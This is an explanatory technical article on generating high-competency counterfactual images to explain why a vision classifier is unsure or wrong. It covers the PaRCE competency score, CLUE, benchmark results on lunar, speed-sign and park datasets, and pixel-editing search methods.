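# Counterfactual images that explain why a vision model is unsure or wrong

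## What a counterfactual image can say about an unsure vision model

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that changes an image-recognition model's response. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems' decisions understandable to people, mostly use these images to show why a model assigned one label rather than another. The images can also show why a model has little confidence in its label.

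A classifier trained to read German speed limit signs, from 30 to 120 km/h, might receive a badly overexposed photograph of one. A separate estimate of the probability that its answer is correct then falls below the level its operators accept. The low estimate doesn't show whether the problem is the light, the focus or the sign itself. A second image shows a similar sign at normal exposure, and its estimate is high. The obvious difference between the two images is the glare, so the glare is the likely reason for the low estimate. Pohland and Tomlin (2025) made image pairs of this kind in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*.

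Competency here means the probability that the classifier's prediction for a given image is correct, and a competency score estimates that probability. An image is low-competency when its score falls below a chosen threshold. A high-competency counterfactual is an image that resembles a low-competency one but scores above the threshold.

### How a classifier produces an answer

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and assigns the picture to one class from a fixed list. The sign classifier has seven classes: 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. It is a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through layers of learned filters until only a feature vector remains, a list of numbers that describes the visual patterns in the image. A final layer turns the feature vector into one raw score $a_c$ per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive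 numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_c$ is the prediction. That largest value tends to be very close to one even when the prediction is wrong, so it is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. The seven values must also add up to one, so a 20 km/h sign, which belongs to none of the seven classes, still has its whole probability divided among seven wrong answers. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) states this formally. Softmax estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training images. The assumption is false for an out-of-distribution image, and this can't be detected from the softmax output.

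A second network, called an autoencoder, can help detect unfamiliar images. Its encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The space of all such lists is the latent space, and the decoder can turn any point in it into an image. The difference between the original and rebuilt images is the reconstruction loss. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary speed limit signs rebuilds ordinary signs well and strange ones badly, so a high loss suggests that the image is unfamiliar. PaRCE, the competency score used for Pohland and Tomlin's counterfactuals, combines this loss with the softmax output.

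### Three sources of doubt

*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) sorts the reasons to distrust a prediction into data uncertainty, model uncertainty and distributional shift.

Data uncertainty comes from noise or overlapping classes. If a sign is so far from the camera that its first digit covers only a handful of pixels, it could be a 30 or an 80, and no classifier could recover the digit from that image. Model uncertainty comes from the limits of what the network has learned. If the training set had very few 100 km/h signs seen from the side, the network may be unsure about another such photograph that a person can read immediately, and more examples would probably fix this. Distributional shift is a mismatch between the training images and later images. The 20 km/h sign is a clear example because the training set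 contained no such signs.

These categories overlap. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) count doubt about inputs far from the training data as model uncertainty. Pohland and Tomlin treat it separately, because the usual measures of model uncertainty often remain overconfident on such inputs. The overexposed sign also fits more than one category, because glare removes detail that the classifier needs and makes the photograph unlike anything in the training set. The same low score can result from any of these situations, although adjusting the camera might fix the problem with the overexposed sign and would not help with the 20 km/h one.

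### The usual objective: a different answer

Counterfactual explanations took their standard mathematical form in work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For one student the explanation was that, with an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0, the model would have predicted an average result. To find such a statement, they held the model $f$ fixed and searched for a new input $x'$ that reaches a desired output $y'$ and stays near the original input $x$:

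$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises missing the target, and $d$ penalises distance from the original. Practitioners raise the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

The choice of distance $d$ affects which explanation the search finds. When Wachter and her co-authors used plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, because grades run over a much shorter scale than exam scores. It raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. They then divided each variable's change by its typical spread and added up absolute changes instead of squares. For the same student, the new explanation raised only the exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9.

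For a classifier, the target is usually a class. Antorán and colleagues write the common form as

$$x_c = \arg\max_{x} \; \big( p(c \mid x) - d(x, x_0) \big)$$

where $x_0$ is the original image and $c$ is a class other than the one the model chose. The result is a class-change counterfactual. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, asked in this way why a network labelled a bird a Crested Auklet and not a Red Faced Cormorant. Their method picked out the beak: with a beak like the cormorant's, the network would have moved towards the other label.

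An image has thousands of pixels, and a search over all of them can often reach its target with an adversarial change, one too small or too meaningless for a person to notice. Wachter and her co-authors recognised that the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision is a counterfactual "by a different name". Such images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so a counterfactual image must be realistic, which is at least as important as being close to the original. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that an adversarial change flips the decision but doesn't show which concepts the model relies on. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, Goyal and colleagues borrowed image features from a real picture of a different bird. Another remedy is to search the latent space of a generative model, so that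 every candidate is an image the decoder can produce.

### A different target: confidence

To explain doubt instead of a label, one replaces the target. Let $\hat\rho(x)$ stand for the competency score of an image. The search then looks for an image that makes

$$\hat\rho(x') - \gamma\, d(x, x')$$

large, where $\gamma$ sets how much closeness counts against confidence. The class $c$ has disappeared from the formula. Pohland and Tomlin accordingly call a counterfactual valid when the competency estimator gives it a high score, whatever class the classifier assigns to it.

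When the search for a counterfactual doesn't fix a target class, one doubtful image can have several good counterfactuals that disagree with each other. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) shows a handwritten digit that one small change turns into a confident 7 and another turns into a confident 9. Together, the counterfactuals show which two readings compete. A counterfactual may also belong to a class other than the true one. For the unseen 20 km/h sign, Pohland and Tomlin's methods replaced the 2 with a digit from a sign the classifier was trained on. Comparing the two images still points to the digit as the source of the trouble, but anyone who trusted the confident answer would read the wrong speed limit.

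When a model is unsure, an explanation of its doubt is more useful than an explanation of its prediction. Antorán and colleagues argue that an uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and that accidents of training, such as the random starting values of the network's weights, may have produced it. Explaining the prediction would then largely mean explaining those accidents. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the test image with the highest model uncertainty, the ordinary counterfactual gives a user no meaningful insight, and the paper recommends rejecting it.

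### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In causal inference, a counterfactual is based on a model of how things in the world affect one another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) applies this kind of counterfactual to portraits, using a causal model that connects the concepts "Young", "Glasses" and "Gray Hair". When the framework sets "Young" to false, it generates several portraits consistent with that intervention, averages over the remaining uncertainty about glasses and hair, and computes how likely the classifier would be to label the person old.

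The corrected speed limit sign was made without a causal model. Antorán and colleagues say they use "counterfactual" in the weaker sense of a change to the input that changes the model's output, and Wachter and her co-authors also make no use of the causal structure of the world. The two sign images show that the classifier's competency score is low for one and high for the other. They don't show why the photograph was overexposed or what the camera would have recorded an hour later.

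*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the classifier as a causal model and defines a counterfactual as a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Generated images seldom meet that condition exactly. If an image meant to change only a sign's exposure also makes the sign slightly smoother, either change could have raised the classifier's score.

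### How the idea developed

Antorán and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for interpreting uncertainty estimates, a 2017 sensitivity analysis that ranks input variables by how strongly small changes in them affect the uncertainty. On handwritten digits, this method had the adversarial problem. Changing an image in the most sensitive direction produced a noisy-looking image that the model was still certain about. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), searches a latent space instead, and in the same example it returned a plausible digit with its lower part corrected. They built CLUE mainly for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over weights rather than a single value for each, and on each dataset they applied it to roughly the 20% of test cases with the highest uncertainty. A year later, Ley and colleagues extended CLUE to generate sets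 of differing counterfactuals and to explain whole groups of uncertain inputs.

A similar method comes from anomaly detection, where a model flags images that deviate from normal data. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) generates versions of anomalous images that the detector would accept as normal. In one test, the normal images were red digits and ones of any colour, and the anomaly was a green seven. A conventional heat map highlighted the horizontal bar that distinguishes a seven from a one, but gave no indication that colour mattered. The counterfactuals showed that either removing the bar or changing the colour would make the image normal. The paper also applies the method to German traffic signs.

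Pohland and Tomlin also began with heat maps. A saliency map is a heat map that shows which pixels or regions of an image influence an output of the model. In their 2024 study of image regions, that output was a competency score that predates PaRCE. The best maps were good at finding unfamiliar objects, but a map of regions is poorly suited to overexposure, which affects the whole image. Pohland and Tomlin ended the study by suggesting work on other features, including image brightness, and they took up that suggestion in their 2025 paper on counterfactuals.

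In 2020, CLUE used counterfactual images to explain low model confidence on handwritten digits. Pohland and Tomlin's claim that their paper is the first, to their knowledge, to explain low confidence this way is therefore too strong if taken literally. Their bibliography lists neither CLUE nor the work of Ley and Liznerski. Their paper did add a confidence score with an explicit term for distributional shift, and a test on images whose defects they knew in advance.

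### The test images

The Berkeley studies grew out of work on outdoor robot navigation, where the researchers had seen small changes in a vehicle's surroundings lead to very unreasonable predictions. The studies use three datasets.

The lunar images come from a simulated moon that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. The classifier distinguishes kinds of terrain, such as smooth ground, bumpy ground, crater edges and crater interiors. All training images show an uninhabited moon, but some test images also include astronauts or human-made structures. The speed limit signs are real photographs from a public German benchmark, and the 20 km/h sign was left out of training. The third dataset shows an outdoor park, with only forest and grass in the training images and the area around a pavilion added in the test images. The work on competency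 scores and saliency maps uses the park dataset, but the counterfactual study does not.

Unfamiliar objects, signs and places are all spatial anomalies, which are defects in one part of the picture. While preparing PaRCE, Pohland and Tomlin also looked for defects that affect the whole picture. They varied seven image properties over 21 values each and measured how accuracy changed. Blurriness and sharpness often made little difference, so they dropped both. The counterfactual study uses the remaining five, together with spatial anomalies, as its six planted causes. The experimenters put these defects into images or selected images that had them, so they know the true reason for the low score. The ranges below come from the PaRCE experiments. A factor of 1 leaves brightness, contrast and saturation unchanged, and 0 means no added noise or pixelation.

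| Planted cause | Lunar images | Speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial anomaly | astronauts or human-made structures | the unseen 20 km/h sign |
| Brightness | 0.5 to 3 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Contrast | 0.25 to 4 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Saturation | 0 to 25 | 0 to 16 |
| Noise | 20 to 120 | 20 to 120 |
| Pixelation | 10 to 40 | 4 to 24 |

For the counterfactual study, Pohland and Tomlin collected 100 low-competency images per cause for each of the lunar and sign datasets, 1,200 in all. They made the images for the five whole-picture defects by altering test images that had high competency scores. This is a strong design, because the alteration must account for the drop in score and a high-scoring version of the same scene exists. Images with spatial anomalies have no such version. For example, there is no photograph of the same scene with a sign the classifier knew in place of the 20 km/h sign. The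 test is also easier than real use, because each altered image has only one defect, while a photograph taken at dusk from a moving vehicle may be dark, noisy and low in contrast all at once.

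## Estimating how likely the model is to be right on an image

An image needs an explanation if its competency score is below a threshold, and the search for a high-competency counterfactual ends when it reaches a similar image with a score above that threshold. Using the classifier's top softmax probability as the score requires no extra computation, but that probability is a poor guide to competency on the images that most need explaining.

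### Why the top softmax probability is a poor trigger

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the raw class scores. In a classifier with seven classes, a top score that leads each of the other six by 3 gives a probability of 0.77. A lead of 6 gives 0.985, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9997. An unfamiliar image therefore gets a top probability near one whenever its features happen to favour one class strongly. Pohland and Tomlin saw this on the lunar images, where the top probability was usually at or close to one, whether the prediction was right or wrong and even when the image contained an astronaut.

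When the scores cluster near one, no threshold works well. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) found that catching 95% of the lunar classifier's mistakes with softmax meant also flagging every correct prediction. Trying to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images had the same result.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give a geometric reason why softmax probabilities can fail to reveal an unfamiliar object. One of their classifiers describes each image with 768 features. For any given image, a small change to these features alters the top probability along only one direction and, to a first approximation, leaves it the same along the other 767. If an unfamiliar object shifts the features mostly in those 767 directions, the top probability barely changes.

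### Splitting competency into two probabilities

PaRCE, short for probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation, starts from the definition of competency. For an image $X$ with true class $f(X)$ and predicted class $\hat c$,

$$\rho(X) = P\big(f(X) = \hat c \mid X\big)$$

Let $D$ be the event that the image is in-distribution. A prediction can be right on an in-distribution image, or it can be right on an out-of-distribution one. Leaving out the second possibility gives a lower bound:

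$$\rho(X) \;\ge\; P\big(f(X) = \hat c \mid X, D\big)\; P(D \mid X)$$

Softmax estimates the first factor, the probability that the label is right if the image is of a familiar kind. The second factor, the probability that the image is of a familiar kind, needs a separate estimate.

The bound is tight for the unseen 20 km/h sign, because none of the seven available answers is right. It can be too pessimistic in other cases. For example, a classifier may still recognise smooth lunar ground with an astronaut in one corner of the picture, but the bound does not include that chance of being right.

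### Estimating familiarity from reconstruction loss

To estimate the second factor, Pohland and Tomlin train an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. Its encoder copies the classifier's architecture and its decoder reverses it. They reason that if the encoder's features don't hold enough information to rebuild an image, the classifier probably isn't capturing the image well either.

They then run the autoencoder on held-out images, which come from the training distribution but played no part in training the classifier. For each class $c$ they fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the reconstruction losses, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. If a new image has loss $\ell(X)$ and belongs to class $c$, the estimated probability that it is in-distribution is

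$$\hat P\big(D \mid f(X)=c\big) = 1 - \phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(X) - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and $z$ is an adjustable tolerance. The estimate is close to one for small losses and falls smoothly towards zero for large ones, passing one half at $\ell(X) = 2\mu_c + z\sigma_c$.

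The $2\mu_c$ looks odd at first. It appears because the derivation subtracts $\mu_c + z\sigma_c$ from the image's loss and then asks how likely a random loss $L_c$ from class $c$ is to exceed what remains:

$$P\big(L_c > \ell(X) - (\mu_c + z\sigma_c)\big)$$

Converting $L_c$ to a standard normal variable subtracts $\mu_c$ a second time. A more conventional test would measure how often a familiar image has a loss at least as large as $\ell(X)$, but it would give an ordinary image a score of only one half. The second subtraction raises the scores of ordinary images towards one, as a usable score requires. It is best understood as a design choice, with the side effect that the turning point depends on the ratio of $\mu_c$ to $\sigma_c$. With $z = 0$, the turning point is four standard deviations above the average loss if $\mu_c$ is four times $\sigma_c$, but only one standard deviation above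 it if the two are equal.

The true class of a new image is unknown, so PaRCE averages over the classes, weighting each by its softmax probability $\hat p_c$. Multiplying by the top probability $\hat p_{\hat c}$ gives the full score:

$$\hat\rho(X) = \hat p_{\hat c} \sum_{c} \hat p_c \left(1 - \phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(X) - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right)$$

The weights are a weak point in the argument. They are softmax probabilities, and the derivation starts from the premise that these are valid only for in-distribution images, but it uses them to estimate whether the image is in-distribution. This matters little when the classes have similar loss distributions, because the weights always add up to one.

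As an invented example, suppose the top softmax probability is 0.9, every class has $\mu = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.005$, and $z = 0$. An image with an average loss of 0.020 gives $(0.020 - 0.040)/0.005 = -4$. Almost none of the bell curve lies below $-4$, so the familiarity factor is about 1 and the score is about 0.90. A loss of 0.045 gives $+1$, which lowers the factor to 0.16 and the score to about 0.14, even though the top softmax probability is still 0.9.

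A score of 0.45 could come from a loss of 0.040, or from an ordinary loss combined with a top probability of 0.45. In the first case, something about the image is unfamiliar, and in the second, the classifier can't decide between classes it knows. Anyone running the system can tell these cases apart by looking at the two factors separately before generating any counterfactuals.

### Calibrating the score

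The remaining unknown is $z$. A larger $z$ makes the score more tolerant of high losses: in the example, raising it from 0 to 1 lifts the score at a loss of 0.045 from 0.14 to 0.45. Pohland and Tomlin choose $z$, to the nearest 0.05, so that the average score over the held-out set $\mathcal X$ comes as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on that set:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{X \in \mathcal X} \hat\rho(X) \;\approx\; \text{accuracy on } \mathcal X$$

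Matching the average is a fairly weak form of calibration. If the classifier is right on 95% of the held-out images, a score of 0.95 for every image would meet the condition but would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The held-out images are also all familiar, so matching their average can't show that a score of 0.3 on an astronaut picture means a 30% chance of being right. Experiments are needed to test whether PaRCE separates good predictions from bad ones.

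### How well PaRCE separates good predictions from bad ones

Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with eleven other scores, including softmax. For each comparison, they report three measures of how well a score separates two groups of images. The table below gives one of them, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad images correctly flagged against the share of good images wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

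The comparison had two parts. The first tested how well each score separates correct predictions on unmodified images from misclassified images and from unfamiliar ones. The second used images with altered brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation. These alterations were divided into three groups: those that left the classifier at least 90% accurate, those that pushed its accuracy below 50%, and a medium group in between.

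| AUROC for separating | Dataset | Softmax | Best of the other ten | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from misclassified | Lunar | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| | Signs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | Park | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Correct from out-of-distribution | Lunar | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| | Signs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| | Park | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| High- from low-accuracy alterations | Lunar | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
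| | Signs | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | Park | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

PaRCE is very good at detecting unfamiliar content, such as astronauts and pavilions. At a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar lunar images, it wrongly flags 8% of the correct predictions, while softmax flags all of them. PaRCE is less good at detecting mistakes on familiar images. Softmax beats it on the lunar data, and PaRCE is barely better than chance on the park data. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant before applying softmax, does far better at detecting mistakes on familiar park images, scoring 0.87, but it scores only 0.56 at detecting unfamiliar park images.

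PaRCE and softmax perform about equally on the signs in the first part of the comparison. A 20 km/h sign looks mostly the same as a 30 km/h sign, so the autoencoder probably reconstructs most of it well and adds little information.

The results for altered images matter most for the counterfactual study, because five of its six planted causes are alterations of this kind. PaRCE does best on all three datasets, but to catch 95% of the low-accuracy images, it also flags between 68% and 77% of the high-accuracy ones. Part of this error comes from how the test defines its groups. If an alteration leaves the classifier 45% accurate, the classifier still gets nearly half of those "bad" images right, so even a perfect estimate of correctness would not reach an AUROC of 1.0.

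The tables list inconsistent figures for how well softmax separates misclassified from unfamiliar lunar images. The AUROC is 0.76, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, is only 0.13. A gap that small limits the AUROC to about 0.62, so the two figures can't come from the same comparison. On the distances alone, PaRCE still does best, with 0.71 against 0.29 for the next best score.

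### Other scores a counterfactual could use

A gradient-based search needs a score that is differentiable with respect to the image, because the gradient shows which small changes would raise the score. PaRCE is differentiable because the softmax output, the reconstruction loss and $\phi$ all are. But its gradient can still be too small to help. In the invented example, a loss of 0.070 gives a familiarity factor of about one in a billion, where the curve is so flat that a small improvement in the image hardly changes the score.

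CLUE, the 2020 method, used the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network. Antorán and colleagues sampled many sets of weights (300 for the handwritten digits), averaged the resulting class probabilities into $\bar p_k$, and computed

$$H = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It can also be split into data uncertainty and model uncertainty, which PaRCE can't separate. The average entropy of the individual predictions measures data uncertainty, and the rest of the total measures model uncertainty, or disagreement between the sampled networks. Suppose one sampled network gives 0.99 to the digit 3 and another gives 0.99 to the digit 8. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so nearly all the uncertainty is model uncertainty.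 If both networks had given an even split, the total would be the same, but all of it would be data uncertainty.

Entropy is differentiable, which CLUE requires, but it can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Antorán and colleagues found that their network's model uncertainty grew along only one axis, although in principle the sampled networks should disagree more as an input moves away from the training data. An input could move far from the data along the other axis without raising the entropy. Pohland and Tomlin left Bayesian networks out of their benchmark because they wanted a method that works with any classifier architecture, but they did test an ensemble of separately trained networks, which measures disagreement in a similar way. On the lunar data, the ensemble had the highest score for detecting misclassified images, 0.93, but scored only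 0.79 for detecting unfamiliar ones.

The competency score in the 2024 saliency study uses the same lower bound as PaRCE and fills in the two factors differently. Pohland and Tomlin took the class probability from a calibrated logistic regression. For the familiarity factor they measured how far an image's feature vector $v$ lies from each class, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d_c = \sqrt{(v - m_c)^{\top} S_c^{-1} (v - m_c)}$$

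where $m_c$ is the average feature vector for the class and $S_c$ is the covariance, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction. A second logistic regression turns these distances into a probability. This score is differentiable too, and it responds only to what reaches the classifier's features. If a classifier ignores colour, a purple speed limit sign and a red one have the same feature vector and get the same score. An autoencoder that rebuilds pixels would probably rebuild the purple sign badly, and PaRCE would mark it down. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the operator wants to hear about every oddity or only about those that could change the answer.

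The PaRCE benchmark included the plain Mahalanobis distance but not this 2024 score. On the altered signs, that distance had an AUROC of 0.31 for separating high-accuracy from low-accuracy alterations, so it usually scored the badly degraded signs as more familiar than the others.

### What newer confidence estimators suggest

Work from 2026 helps explain the mixed results for PaRCE. Shin and Kim report that distance scores built to detect out-of-distribution images consistently do worse than softmax at catching a classifier's mistakes, because softmax already contains most of what they measure. Their own detector, CANARY, looks for what softmax leaves out. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most and keeps the remainder. It then measures the distance from that remainder to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. Finally,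 it converts both this distance and the softmax probability into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ using ordinary validation images. On their main measure, CANARY ranked predictions at least as well as softmax in 382 of 385 tests, each of which paired a classifier with a type of shifted image. The gains can be tiny. AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same architecture, with the larger gain for the version whose softmax scores were worse.

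PaRCE has no such weight and multiplies its two factors directly. Among familiar images, differences in reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to whether the label is right, so multiplying by a factor based on that loss could worsen a ranking that softmax had roughly correct. This would explain why PaRCE does worse than softmax on misclassified lunar and park images, though nobody appears to have tested a weighted version.

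CANARY can't directly replace PaRCE in a counterfactual search. Its percentiles move in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and its output is a ranking rather than a probability. An operator could use CANARY to pick out doubtful images and PaRCE to generate the counterfactuals, but each counterfactual would then explain a different score from the one used to flag the image. The same problem arises with a hit-or-miss prober, a second network trained to predict whether the classifier's answer is right, unless the search also uses the prober's output as its target.

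*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores instead of one, accepting a prediction only if the image passes a familiarity threshold and the label passes a separate confidence threshold. Its main measure reports the best result over all pairs of thresholds, so the combination can't do worse than either score alone. This somewhat overstates how well the approach would work in practice, because an operator has to set the thresholds before seeing the test images. Familiarity scores helped a lot when the new images were very different from the training set, but only marginally when they were similar. PaRCE shows the same pattern, with a large advantage on lunar images with astronauts and none on the 20 km/h signs.

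Using two thresholds also helps with explanation. We learn something about the cause from which check an image fails, and we can limit the counterfactual search to that check.

### Setting the threshold

When Antorán and colleagues applied their 20% rule with CLUE to handwritten digits, the entropy threshold was 0.5, about the entropy of an 80/20 split between two digits. A rule like this controls the workload but doesn't show how many of the selected cases the model gets wrong.

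If the score really is a probability, the operator can calculate the threshold from how bad each outcome would be. Suppose misreading a sign is five times as bad as asking a person to look. If asking counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from accepting the classifier's answer is five times the probability that it is wrong, so accepting is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. Scores with no fixed range make this harder, and the operator usually needs examples of out-of-distribution images to choose a sensible threshold.

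Pohland and Tomlin used a threshold of 0.8 in their robot navigation experiments. On the lunar images, nearly all correct predictions scored close to 1 and most unfamiliar images scored below 0.3. Misclassified images were spread between 0.3 and 1.0, so some of them pass a threshold of 0.8. The counterfactual study refers only to "some competency threshold" without giving its value, even though the value determines how much an image has to change. PaRCE can never exceed the top softmax probability, so at a threshold of 0.8 a successful counterfactual must have both a top probability and a familiarity factor above 0.8.

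The navigation experiments also show that a warning is of little use without a reason. A simulated lunar vehicle with no competency score collided with something in 70% of its runs. When a low score made it back up and turn, collisions fell to 4%, but the vehicle ran out of time in 90% of runs. The score signaled that something was wrong but not what to avoid. Adding regional competency maps, which show where the unfamiliar part of the image is, reduced timeouts to between 0% and 12% of runs, depending on the controller.

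### Blind spots carry over to the explanation

A counterfactual for low competency shows what would raise the competency score. It can explain the classifier's actual reliability only as far as the score tracks it, and the score can be too high or too low.

PaRCE's score can be high when it should be low. PaRCE assumes that unfamiliar images are hard to rebuild, and *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder that compresses points in a plane to a single number. If its training points all lie near the origin along the line $y = x$, it learns that line and will also rebuild the point (1000, 1000) perfectly, even though that point is far from all the training data. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders, on both tabular data and real images. When this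 happens in PaRCE, the familiarity factor stays near one, so only softmax can lower the score, and softmax is least reliable on unfamiliar images. The score can then stay high, in which case the system doesn't generate a counterfactual.

The score can also be low when the classifier is right. If the autoencoder can't reproduce fine gravel, a photograph of a gravelly crater gets a high reconstruction loss even when the classifier labels it correctly. A search for a higher score would then tend to smooth the gravel away, and anyone comparing the two images would wrongly conclude that gravel makes the classifier less reliable.

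## Generating an image on which the model is confident

Pohland and Tomlin generate high-competency counterfactuals in five ways. Image Gradient Descent and Feature Gradient Descent edit the pixels of the doubtful image. Autoencoder Reconstruction, Latent Gradient Descent and Latent Nearest Neighbors decode a new image from the latent space of the autoencoder inside PaRCE. None of the five methods needs low-competency images for training, so an operator doesn't have to know in advance what will go wrong.

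### Editing the pixels

Image Gradient Descent (IGD) treats every pixel value as adjustable. For an original image $X$ and a candidate $X'$, its loss is the competency objective with the sign reversed, so that lower is better:

$$\mathcal L(X') = -\hat\rho(X') + \gamma\, d(X, X')$$

1. Set $X'$ equal to $X$.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move the pixels a small step against the gradient.
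4. Stop if the new score is above the threshold or the search has used up its allowed steps. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The distance $d$ is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which, despite its name, is higher when two images look less alike. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) studied it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because pixel-by-pixel differences match human judgement badly. For example, blurring a photograph visibly changes it a lot while barely changing its pixel values. They collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them from people who chose which of two distorted versions of a small image patch was closer to the original. The activations of trained neural networks predicted these choices much better than the standard formulas did.

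To compute LPIPS, one passes both images through a trained classifier and compares the activations at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), for example, uses five convolutional layers of a network called VGG16. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes the distance as

$$D = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \big(F^l_{hw} - F'^{\,l}_{hw}\big) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $F^l_{hw}$ and $F'^{\,l}_{hw}$ are the two images' activations at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$. The weights $w_l$, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to the human judgements, scale each channel of the difference. The formula then squares the scaled differences, adds them across channels, averages over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions and sums over the layers.

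Feature Gradient Descent (FGD) also changes pixels, but it measures distance between the feature vectors $v(X)$ and $v(X')$ that the classifier passes to its final layer:

$$\mathcal L(X') = -\hat\rho(X') + \gamma\, d\big(v(X), v(X')\big)$$

1. Set $X'$ equal to $X$ and store $v(X)$.
2. Compute $v(X')$, the loss and the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a small step against the gradient.
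4. Stop at the threshold or at the step limit, as in IGD. Otherwise go back to step 2.

By default, $d$ is the negative of the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of exactly 1, because the measure ignores length.

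FGD's two terms conflict more than IGD's do. The softmax factor in PaRCE depends only on the feature vector, so if the features stay fixed, the search can raise only the familiarity factor. An image with a top softmax probability of 0.6 could then never pass a threshold of 0.8. But the distance term uses cosine similarity, so doubling the feature vector leaves that term unchanged. It also roughly doubles the gaps between the class scores, which pushes the top softmax probability towards one. The classifier becomes more confident, but a person comparing the two images may learn nothing about the original's defect.

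### Why a pixel search ends in nearly invisible changes

Suppose an overexposed sign has a score of 0.14 and there are two candidate counterfactuals. Candidate A is the same overexposed sign with a faint pattern over it, and it has a score of 0.92 at an LPIPS distance of 0.01. Candidate B is a properly exposed sign with a score of 0.95 at a distance of 0.47. With $\gamma = 1$, the losses are −0.91 for A and −0.48 for B, so A is the better solution by a wide margin. B has the lower loss only if

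$$-0.95 + 0.47\gamma < -0.92 + 0.01\gamma$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.065. (The numbers are invented.)

LPIPS is working as intended here when it gives a small distance to changes that people barely notice, but those changes explain nothing. A more accurate model of human vision would give A an even smaller distance.

Lowering $\gamma$ doesn't solve the problem either. IGD starts at the original image and stops at the first candidate above the threshold. Images like A are close to the starting point, so the search is likely to reach one and stop long before it gets near B, even with $\gamma = 0$.

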